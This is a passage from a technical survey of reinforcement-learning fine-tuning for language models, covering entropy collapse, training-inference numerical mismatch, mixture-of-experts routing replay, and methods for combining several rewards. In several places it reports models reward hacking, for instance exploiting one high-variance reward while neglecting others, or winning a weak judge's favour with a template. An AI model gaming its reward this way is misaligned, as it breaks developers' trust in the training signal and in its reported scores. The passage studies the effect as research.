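Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of a model's responses. A common response with an above-average reward appears in many groups and gains probability each time, while an equally good but rare one may never appear. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which falls as the model concentrates its probability on fewer choices for the next token. In Yang and colleagues' ordinary runs, entropy fell late in training and the answers began to follow a template.

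This loss of variety makes the other failures worse. Similar responses earn similar rewards, which weakens GRPO's training signal, and a template that scores well with a weak judge spreads to every prompt. A stronger KL penalty or a lower learning rate helps preserve variety. Yang and colleagues' random checklists also kept the answers more varied.

### Two engines with different probabilities

Some runs collapse even with a sound reward and sensible settings. Since 2025, researchers have traced many of these collapses to using one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them. Both programs hold the same weights but add numbers in different orders. Because computers round after each addition, the two programs give the same token different probabilities. The model therefore trains on responses sampled from a different distribution than the one the training program computes.

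Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show which tokens this affects most. If the training program gives a token probability p and the inference engine gives it q, then

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the difference between the two engines in log-odds. Suppose e^ε is 3. For a token with p = 0.99 the ratio is only 1.02, but for one with p = 0.1 it is 2.8. The same disagreement hardly matters when the model is confident and matters a great deal when it is not.

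It was unclear for some time whether the mismatch causes collapse or only accompanies it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that it causes collapse, by comparing two runs that differed only in their inference engine. Both runs trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on math problems. With vLLM, a standard engine, the validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With an engine that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly, it reached 0.534.

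A smaller model without experts also failed under GRPO with vLLM. Its training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps and was close to zero after step 1,665, whereas it stayed at around 0.93 with the exact engine. Two other random seeds gave the same outcome. KL readings looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

The exact engine is somewhat slower, so most remedies keep both engines and try to reduce or correct the mismatch. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to the number format. Most developers use BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 also takes 16 bits, but its next number after 1 is about 1.001. Its range is much narrower, so the program has to rescale gradients to keep small ones from being rounded to zero. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch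 about 24 times smaller.

To test how numerical precision affects training, Qi and colleagues kept only 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one training framework and 84% in another before collapsing, whereas FP16 runs reached about 99%. Running only the inference engine in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but made generation nearly three times slower.

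Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Beyond Precision* that FP16 did not prevent collapse in their tests. They found that the mismatch grows during training and that cutting the learning rate to a tenth keeps it small. A low rate from the start would waste time, so their program uses the timing of a surge in response length to set when it starts halving the rate. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, some 200 steps before the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed.

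A third approach is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by p/q to compensate for the mismatch. A few tokens have enormous ratios, so in practice the program has to cap the ratio. Yu and colleagues use a stricter cap for tokens the model is confident about. They compared this method with nine alternatives on three mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the average score on five math tests, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

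| Model | No correction | FP16 | Yu and colleagues' cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 34.8 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 37.2 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.3 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

FP16 made almost no difference here. One likely reason is that all three are mixture-of-experts models, and finer rounding doesn't guarantee that both engines choose the same experts. Still, Qi and colleagues got better results with FP16 on a model of this kind, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved. FP16 is worth trying because it doesn't reduce speed, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. The new cap beat the best alternative by less than a point on each model, which is a weaker result than it appears in the table.

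Corrections like these usually need an extra pass through the model. Qi and colleagues report that this adds about 25% to training compute, which agrees with the operation count for a run without a reference model, where the pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the existing 8.

### When the experts change

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring one. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, passed about 20 million tokens through both the training and inference engines. Roughly 10% of the routers chose differently, and 94% of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

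One remedy, routing replay, records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training program use the same ones. This halved the KL divergence between the two, bringing it close to that of a model without experts. Ordinary GRPO crashed at step 60, with a best average score of 62.2 on four math tests. Capped importance sampling postponed the crash to step 105 and raised the best score to 66.2. With replay, the run completed all 180 steps and reached 71.8, and each step took only 3.45% longer. These are single runs, but replay also prevented a crash on a software-engineering task and on a second model.

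*Miles v0.1* (2026), a training framework for production use, includes routing replay as an option. *PR2* (2026) points out that an expert the updated router would now choose may receive no training, because replay follows the old choices. *Router Drift Control* (2026) also analyzes the resulting bias in the updates. Replay is probably still worth using in a run that would otherwise crash.

### How instability adds to the bill

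Developers rarely know in advance which settings will avoid these failures, so they do extra runs to find stable ones. Trying four values of β and three learning rates, with three seeds each, takes 36 runs. At the 1,223 GPU-hours of the 30B run in the previous section, that would be about 44,000 GPU-hours, and summing several rewards adds more settings to tune. Few developers can afford this at full size, so they tune on smaller models or use only one seed.

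Results from a single seed can be misleading. In Yu and colleagues' tests of importance sampling with a fixed cap, scores on grade-school math had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across three runs with the same settings. Their main comparison of ten methods therefore took 90 training runs, not counting further tests of individual design choices.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, limit how much work is lost when a run fails. To resume training, a checkpoint needs at least the full-precision weights and Adam's two running averages, or about 84 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. Checkpoints also need testing, which Ma and colleagues did every five steps. Going back to the last checkpoint before a crash may not help if the damage began hundreds of steps earlier. Some runs have to be discarded, like the three failed attempts that added 46% to Cheng and colleagues' GPU-hours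 for reinforcement learning.

### Reproducing failures on a smaller model

Finding the cause of a failure can take many more runs. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing the failure on a reduced copy of the model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, the copy keeps 16 of the 256 experts in each layer. The method groups experts that have similar router weights, work on the same tokens and receive similar inputs, then keeps the most-used expert from each group and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

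One training step of the full model took 50 minutes on 512 NPUs (Huawei's AI chips), or 426.7 NPU-hours. A step of the reduced model took 12 minutes on 64 NPUs, or 12.8 NPU-hours, about 33 times less.

The evidence that reduced models fail in the same way as full models is more limited than the evidence for the savings. Wang and colleagues deliberately lowered the precision of the rollout probabilities in one test and stopped the program from updating the model in another. In both tests, the reduced and full models responded in the same direction but by different amounts. The first test used a much milder reduction of a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B with 48 of its 128 experts, which saved only about 55%. Wang and colleagues do not name DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model in any fault test, so it is unclear whether its reduced copy reproduces failures equally well.

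A reduced model can also miss failures that depend on how capable the model is. The small DeepSeek copy solved 58.5% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 95.0% for the original. If all the problems were equally hard, about two thirds of the original's groups of eight would have equal rewards, but under 2% of the copy's would. The copy could therefore hide a shortage of useful groups, meaning those with unequal rewards. Wang and colleagues caution that scaling a model down doesn't by itself preserve the conditions for reward hacking, since a weaker model may not learn to exploit the reward. A reduced model could also miss faults that appear only when hundreds of chips work together. Reduced models seem more useful for checking a suspected software or precision error than for predicting whether a full run will succeed.

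### How supervised training fails

Supervised methods avoid the feedback loop but have other problems, such as forgetting. Training on a narrow set of examples can weaken abilities that those examples don't exercise. The ordinary SFT loss has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so developers usually mix in broader data or stop training early.

SFT also trains the model to continue good responses that someone else wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own. If it has a 1% chance per token of making a mistake unlike anything in its training data, 72% of 128-token responses will contain at least one such mistake, and SFT doesn't train the model to recover. Reinforcement learning trains on responses with these mistakes, because the model generates the responses itself.

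DPO has the same limitation when its preference pairs come from other models. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that DPO shows the same rise and fall in quality, sometimes before finishing one pass through its data.

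These failures usually take less compute to fix, because a rerun uses the same data and needs no rollouts. For Cheng and colleagues' 30B model, repeating either SFT or DPO would take less than a tenth of the GPU-hours of the second stage of reinforcement learning.

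## Combining several rewards in one training run

A run with several rewards can collapse for the same reasons as a run with one, and it also has problems of its own. A weighted sum of the rewards requires nothing beyond the extra reward models, but the weights often don't have the effect their sizes suggest.

### The reward that varies most dominates

An objective's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its reward. Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3, harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, the sum has a correlation of 0.95 with helpfulness and only 0.32 with harmlessness, so the model learns mostly to be helpful. Weights of 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness would give both objectives the same influence.

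*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO has this bias toward high-variance rewards, and that the bias encourages reward hacking, because a model can raise the total by exploiting one reward and neglecting the rest. The paper proposes rescaling each reward by its variance, which prevented the hacking in simple choice problems, translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and instruction following.

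A developer can do something similar before training by having the SFT model answer a sample of prompts, measuring the spread of each reward over those answers, and dividing each reward by its spread. This takes one round of rollouts. With PPO, the developer also has to choose β again, because dividing every reward by 3 has the same effect on the trained model as tripling β.

### What GRPO loses by adding first

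GRPO loses further information because it normalizes rewards after adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two rewards that are each 0 or 1 and groups of two responses. If one response meets neither goal and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so the better response gets the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both.

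GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding. For response j, the advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

With both weights set to 1, a response that meets both goals now gets 0.71 for each, or 1.41 in total. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

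| Totals in the group | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |

GRPO loses only information about how much one prompt's group should count compared with another's. Within a group, it still ranks responses correctly. For example, total rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1, 0 and 1.

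GDPO doesn't recover every difference either. Suppose three responses in a group each meet exactly one of two goals. One reward is always 1 when the other is 0, so with equal weights the two sets of advantages cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, which is true of each reward separately but not of the equally weighted sum.

Separate normalization also changes what training maximizes. Each reward's effective weight becomes w_k divided by that reward's spread in the group, which differs from prompt to prompt. A user who chooses equal weights is indifferent between responses whose rewards have the same sum, such as (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). In *BalCapRLa*, which trains models to describe images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) object that GRPO can't distinguish such responses. GDPO can distinguish them only by departing from the user's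 weights. This may help the model learn, but the preference vector then describes less exactly what training maximizes.

### How much separate normalization helps

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use, with a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format and a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The two rewards have very different ranges, so some of the gain may come from correcting their scale rather than from recovering lost information.

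GRPO without the division did much worse, and its format score was 0%. This is probably because the calls in some groups are all equally wrong and differ only in format. Without the division, groups whose correctness scores vary by several points outweigh these small differences.

The second test rewarded correct answers to math problems and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students.

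| Model | Accuracy: original | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives, but neither matched the original models' accuracy. For the two larger models, GDPO's advantage was mainly in keeping to the length limit. In ten comparisons, one for each model on each of the five math tests, GDPO always had fewer overlong responses than GRPO, but its accuracy was higher in only five and lower in four.

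A third test on programming added a reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, this reward lowered the share of faulty programs by 4 to 11 percentage points on four benchmarks, but it also lowered the share of test cases passed by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With three rewards, GRPO passed about the same share of test cases as GDPO but produced more faulty programs and more overlong responses.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) independently compared GDPO with GRPO by training the same two model sizes on the tool-use task and scoring them on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored 1.3 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model but 0.7 points lower with the larger one. Each GDPO step took 3% to 4% longer than a GRPO step.

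Given its computing requirements, GDPO is worth trying whenever a GRPO run has rewards on different scales or several pass-or-fail goals. *LightningRL* (2026) uses separate normalization to make a language model both accurate and fast, and reports fewer pairs of responses with nearly equal advantages. Ye and colleagues use separate normalization for continuous rewards. Their complete method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's scores on three caption benchmarks that measure different qualities. A rival model scored higher on the benchmark for useful detail, but its captions were more than twice as long, and it did worse than the untrained model in head-to-head caption comparisons.

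### Easy rewards and finished ones

Even after normalization, the model tends to learn the easiest objective first. In Liu and colleagues' math runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. With the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit.

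The model did better when the easy reward was conditional on the hard one, so that it earned the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. GRPO with the same conditional reward reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of responses over the limit. A conditional reward adds no computation and suits objectives with a clear order of priority, such as correctness before brevity.

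Once the model has mastered an easy reward, the remaining differences in that reward between responses are mostly noise, but the reward keeps its full weight. Separate normalization can make this worse because it scales every reward to the same spread. In an example from He and colleagues, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become advantages of 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real difference in the other reward.

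*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward weights during training. Its main method computes a separate gradient for each objective, then takes the dot product of each one with the sum of all the gradients. The larger the dot product, the more weight the objective gains, so an objective gains weight if its gradient is still large or if improving it also improves the others.

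In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on math problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness soon fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the checkpoints on the run's Pareto front averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens. The best of three fixed weightings had the same accuracy but used 831 tokens. The run also reached its front in fewer steps, averaging 62.6 compared with 71.5.

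The method can take more GPU time even when it needs fewer steps, because every step requires extra passes through the model to compute the separate gradients. When He and colleagues measured it with two rewards, steps took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long. At that rate, a run with 12% fewer steps would still take more than twice the GPU time. Lu and colleagues use gradients from only the middle layers, which may take less GPU time. The method suits a developer who has no particular preference vector in mind, since it sets the balance automatically.

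For developers who do have one, Lu and colleagues offer a variant based on hypervolume, the volume of reward space that a set of trade-offs dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. After each step, the program tests the model on validation problems. It multiplies the next rewards by up to 2 if the result extends the front and halves them otherwise. The factor is the same for every objective, so it changes the size of the updates but not the balance between objectives. Under GRPO's usual formula, the factor cancels out when the program divides by the standard deviation. Unsurprisingly, the gains were uneven, and two of the three algorithms tested needed slightly more steps than with fixed weights.

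Stage-aware weighting (SAW), He and colleagues' own method, takes much less compute. It sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation in the batch divided by its mean. If 20% of responses earn a format reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the coefficient is 2. A second reward that the model has nearly mastered, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.09, has a coefficient of 0.1, so the format reward gets 95% of the weight.

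SAW lengthened each step by less than 3%. On tool use, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for the smaller model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for the larger one. On a summarization task, the combined score for quality and conciseness rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. SAW raised GDPO's scores on these tasks by at most one point. These gains are small, and the scores are averages over repeated evaluations, which don't show how much results vary between training runs. The same language model scored the summaries during training and in the final test, so reward hacking could explain part of the summarization gain.

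A larger problem is that the coefficient depends on where a reward's zero is set. Adding 10 to both rewards in the example would not change which responses are better, but it would shift the weights from 95% and 5% to 83% and 17%. Learned reward models have no natural zero, a difficulty He and colleagues acknowledge. SAW therefore suits rule-based rewards with known limits better than learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

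Changing the reward weights doesn't remove a conflict between objectives either. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were less accurate whatever weights they used, and their methods improved the results only a little.

### Whether weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front

Lu and colleagues also object to fixed weights on theoretical grounds, because a weighted sum can't reach parts of the Pareto front that curve inward. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, which earn rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. No response dominates the balanced one, and many users might prefer it. But if the two weights sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme responses scores at least 0.5 and no choice of weights selects the balanced one, which always scores 0.4.

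The Tchebyshev criterion does select it. This criterion compares each objective's average reward J_k with an ideal value z_k and makes the largest weighted shortfall as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_k\; w_k\,\big(z_k - J_k(\pi)\big)$$

The table uses equal weights and an ideal of 1 for both objectives.

| What the model does | Average rewards | Weighted sum (higher is better) | Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) |
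|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the first response | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always gives the second response | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always gives the balanced response | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Flips a coin between the first two | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The objection fails because a language model can vary its responses, and the last row shows that flipping a coin between the extremes beats the balanced response on both objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that mixing two policies always gives the average of their rewards, weighted by how often each is used. The average rewards of all possible policies, including random ones, therefore form a convex set, which has no inward curves. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that this set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov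 Decision Processes* (2026) adds that reaching the optimum never requires mixing more than K non-random policies, as long as the criterion always counts an improvement as better.

The same reasoning applies to model D, which no preference vector selected in the invented table of five models. Using model E for 80% of responses and model B for the rest matches D's helpfulness of 3.0 and raises harmlessness from 8 to 9.4.

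On a flat side of the Pareto front, the weights in a weighted sum may not determine which policy training will find. With equal weights, for example, both extremes and the coin flip between them score 0.5. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* favors the Tchebyshev criterion partly because it gives more control.

In RLHF, though, the KL penalty already removes this ambiguity and makes the trade-off change smoothly with the weights. Suppose the starting model gives all three responses equal probability and β is 0.2. With equal weights, the exact solution gives each extreme response a probability of 38% and the balanced one 23%, for average rewards of (0.48, 0.48). Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 change the averages to (0.66, 0.30).

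Any remaining limit has other causes. One network may be unable to represent the mixture of two others, and training may not reach the best model the network could represent. Lu and colleagues refer to this when they describe the relation between a network's parameters and its rewards as complicated, but their experiments do not separate this effect from faster learning.

Mixtures may also be unacceptable. If a model answers a question about a dangerous chemical with full instructions half the time and refuses the other half, its average reward is reasonable, but a careful partial answer is clearly better. The program can apply the Tchebyshev criterion to each response separately, using the negative of the response's largest weighted shortfall from the ideal values as its reward. The balanced response earns −0.3, while the extremes and any mixture of them earn −0.5. This adds almost no computation,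 but the developer has to choose the ideal values and put the rewards on comparable scales.

### Updates that harm no objective

Gradient-based methods deal with conflicts between objectives at each update. Suppose a model has two parameters and its two objectives have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 3). An update improves an objective if its dot product with that objective's gradient is positive. The average of the two gradients is (−1, 1.5), which improves the second objective but harms the first.

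The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Here it puts a weight of 0.84 on g₁ and 0.16 on g₂, which gives (0.36, 0.48). This update improves both objectives by the same amount. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest vector is zero and training stops. The model is then at a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective, although a much better model may exist elsewhere.

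Improving all objectives equally is wasteful if one is already nearly as good as it can be. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales the gradients to the same length before looking for the shortest vector. The objective with the larger gradient, which probably has more left to gain, then improves faster.

| Method | Update | Effect on objective 1 | Effect on objective 2 |
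|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1, 1.5) | −1 | 7.5 |
| MGDA | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| GAPO with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.66, 0.14) | 0.66 | −1.55 |

The version in the last row takes a preference vector. It only weights the rescaled gradients, so it no longer guarantees that every objective improves.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to be helpful and harmless, with PPO as the underlying algorithm. The scores below come from the same reward models they used in training.

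| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |

GAPO did better than MGDA on both objectives. In a separate comparison, the version of GAPO with preferences usually did better than MORLHF when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse when the weight was 0.2 or 0.8. GAPO therefore seems most useful for a balanced compromise between objectives that conflict strongly.

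For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing a full gradient at 4 bytes per parameter would take another 28 GB for each objective. GAPO avoids this by balancing the objectives with gradients from only the last layer, which should add little time. But the guarantee of harming no objective then holds only approximately for the rest of the network.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. PPO gives each token an advantage for each objective. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then uses the smallest value for each token. A token with advantages of 3 and 0.5 counts as 0.5, and one with 3 and −1 counts as 0. The model therefore learns only from tokens that are good for every objective, and never directly learns to avoid bad ones.

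He and Maghsudi calculate that balancing ten objectives in a model with 10 billion parameters takes about 10¹² operations with MGDA and 10 with PAMA. Both figures are small compared with the training step itself, which by the usual count takes over 4 × 10¹⁵ operations for 512 responses of 128 tokens, even in a model with 7 billion parameters. PAMA's more useful saving is that it avoids the extra passes and memory that separate gradients require. A PAMA step needs about the same resources as an ordinary PPO step, and He and Maghsudi used the method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

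The evidence for PAMA's results is weaker. It did better than a weighted sum in all three main tests, but these paired response length with positive sentiment, humor or harmlessness, and length is easy to increase and need not conflict with any of them. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for their math task, it reached 36% accuracy with responses of over 1,900 tokens, while fixed weights reached 83% with about 700. The original code was not public, so the reimplementation may contain an error. Another possible explanation is that few tokens were good for accuracy, conciseness and clarity at once. PAMA may suit training runs where memory is limited and the objectives mostly agree.

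In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that never letting an objective get worse during training leaves models stuck at poor compromises, because reaching a better one may require a temporary loss on one objective. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus, shrinks a negative advantage when the other objectives gain enough. With three equally weighted objectives, advantages of 2, 1 and −1, and a temperature of 1, the method reduces the −1 to −0.21. At the lower temperatures that worked best, the result would be close to zero.

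One comparison used Llama-3.1-8B trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a language model grading the responses from 0 to 10. Pareto-lenient consensus averaged 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO and 6.49 for Rewards-in-Context, the supervised method. But a model trained on one objective alone averaged 7.13, higher than both baselines, so the baselines were weak. The results also varied erratically with the temperature. On humor and helpfulness, the combined reward was 2.72 at a temperature of 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1.

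The method needs a value model with one output per objective but no separate gradients, so it adds little overhead. It suits objectives such as humor and helpfulness, where a temporary loss does no damage. It is riskier for safety, because a harmful response that is very helpful can receive only a small part of its penalty.

### Turning one objective into a floor

Constrained training treats safety as a requirement instead of something to trade. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, gives each response a cost c that is positive if the response is harmful, and maximizes helpfulness while keeping the cost at or below zero. The program maximizes r − λc, where r is the helpfulness reward, and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

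$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\bar{c}\,\big)$$

Here c̄ is the average cost of recent responses and η sets the speed of adjustment. With λ at 1 and η at 0.1, an average cost of 2 raises λ to 1.2, and an average cost of −2 lowers it to 0.8. The method is in effect a weighted sum whose safety weight adjusts automatically during training. Apart from the cost model, it adds hardly any computation per step, but Li and colleagues consider it more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF because the multiplier and the model change together.

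In their comparison, Safe RLHF more than doubled the helpfulness score but barely changed harmlessness. They suspect that the starting model already nearly met the safety limit, so λ fell quickly and training stopped improving safety. Safe RLHF is meant to satisfy the limit, not to maximize safety beyond it, so ranking the methods by their average score on both objectives puts it at a disadvantage. If the developers wanted a safer model, they should have set a stricter limit.

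A more serious weakness is that a single multiplier controls only the average. The Safe RLHF model met the limit with an average harmlessness of 1.83, yet 32% of its responses were harmful according to the cost model. Constrained training therefore suits a developer who can state an acceptable average, such as a maximum rate of harmful responses, and define the cost to match. If every response must meet a minimum level of harmlessness, a conditional reward is a better fit, because it rewards helpfulness only in responses that meet that level.

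## Serving many preferences: separate, merged or conditioned models

Even a run that combines its rewards well produces one model with one trade-off between objectives. Serving P preference vectors can take P such runs, one for each vector; K runs, one for each objective, whose models are then combined; or one run that trains a model to take the preference vector as input. Fewer runs usually mean more approximation or more computation at inference.

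### A separate model for each preference

For MORLHF with weights in steps of 0.1, choosing a preference vector means dividing ten tenths among K objectives, so the number of runs is

$$P = \binom{K+9}{K-1}$$

| Objectives (K) | Runs with steps of 0.1 | Runs with steps of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 66 | 21 |
| 4 | 286 | 56 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |

A coarser grid needs fewer runs but leaves large gaps between the available trade-offs. In the previous section's example with three responses, a step of just 0.1 turned an even balance into a clear lead for one objective. A user who wanted something in between would have to accept one of those two.

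Storage is less of a problem than training. Sixty-six full copies of a model with 7 billion parameters take 924 GB, but developers can instead store one shared base model and, for each preference, a set of LoRA matrices called an adapter. The adapters in *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) take 0.19 GB each, so 66 of them add about 13 GB to the 14 GB base model. Running each model takes as much compute as running an ordinary one.

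MORLHF optimizes each trade-off directly, but any of its separate runs can go wrong. A method that beats it therefore hasn't necessarily found better trade-offs than reinforcement learning can reach, even though researchers often treat MORLHF as an upper limit on what methods that need less compute can achieve. Kong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts that often ask for harmful help, and rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1. With all the weight on safety, the MORLHF model scored 0.65, while a safety specialist with the same objective and the same listed settings scored 0.96. The most likely explanation is that the MORLHF run went badly.

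### Averaging the weights of specialists

Rewarded Soups, a method that Rame, Couairon and colleagues introduced in *Rewarded soups* (2023), does K runs from the same SFT model, each on a single reward. To serve a preference vector, the program averages the specialists' parameters:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k$$

Here θ_k stands for all the parameters of specialist k. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.50 in the harmlessness specialist, it is 0.35 in the merged model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Merging takes little computation, and the merged model runs as fast as any other of its size.

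*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) shows how averaging the parameters of specialist models relates to MORLHF. Suppose training takes plain gradient steps of size η, and g_k is the direction that improves objective k. After one step from a shared starting point θ, specialist k has parameters θ + ηg_k. The weighted average of the specialists is θ + ηΣw_k g_k, which is exactly what one MORLHF step would produce. From the second step on, each specialist computes its direction at a different point, so the average gradually departs from MORLHF's path.

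Their own method merges the specialists every m steps and restarts them all from the merged model. Setting m to 1 gives MORLHF, and merging only at the end gives Rewarded Soups. Values in between keep the specialists closer together, but each run serves only one preference vector, because that vector sets the merging weights during training.

Rame and colleagues state what has to hold for Rewarded Soups to be useful. For every objective k, with J_k as its average reward,

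$$J_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\,J_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward from choosing a specialist at random for each response, with probabilities w. Averaging the weights is worthwhile only if it does at least as well as this random choice. Rame and colleagues call the condition a working hypothesis. They prove that it approximately holds in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, a simplification that is reasonable when the specialists stay close together. Otherwise, they rely on experiments.

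Those experiments used PPO and LoRA to train LLaMA 7B to summarize news and Reddit posts, answer programming questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. The merged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, and on both summarization tasks their front had much the same shape as MORLHF's. On the other tasks, however, the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Such rewards conflict much less than helpfulness and harmlessness do, so these tasks were fairly easy tests of merging.

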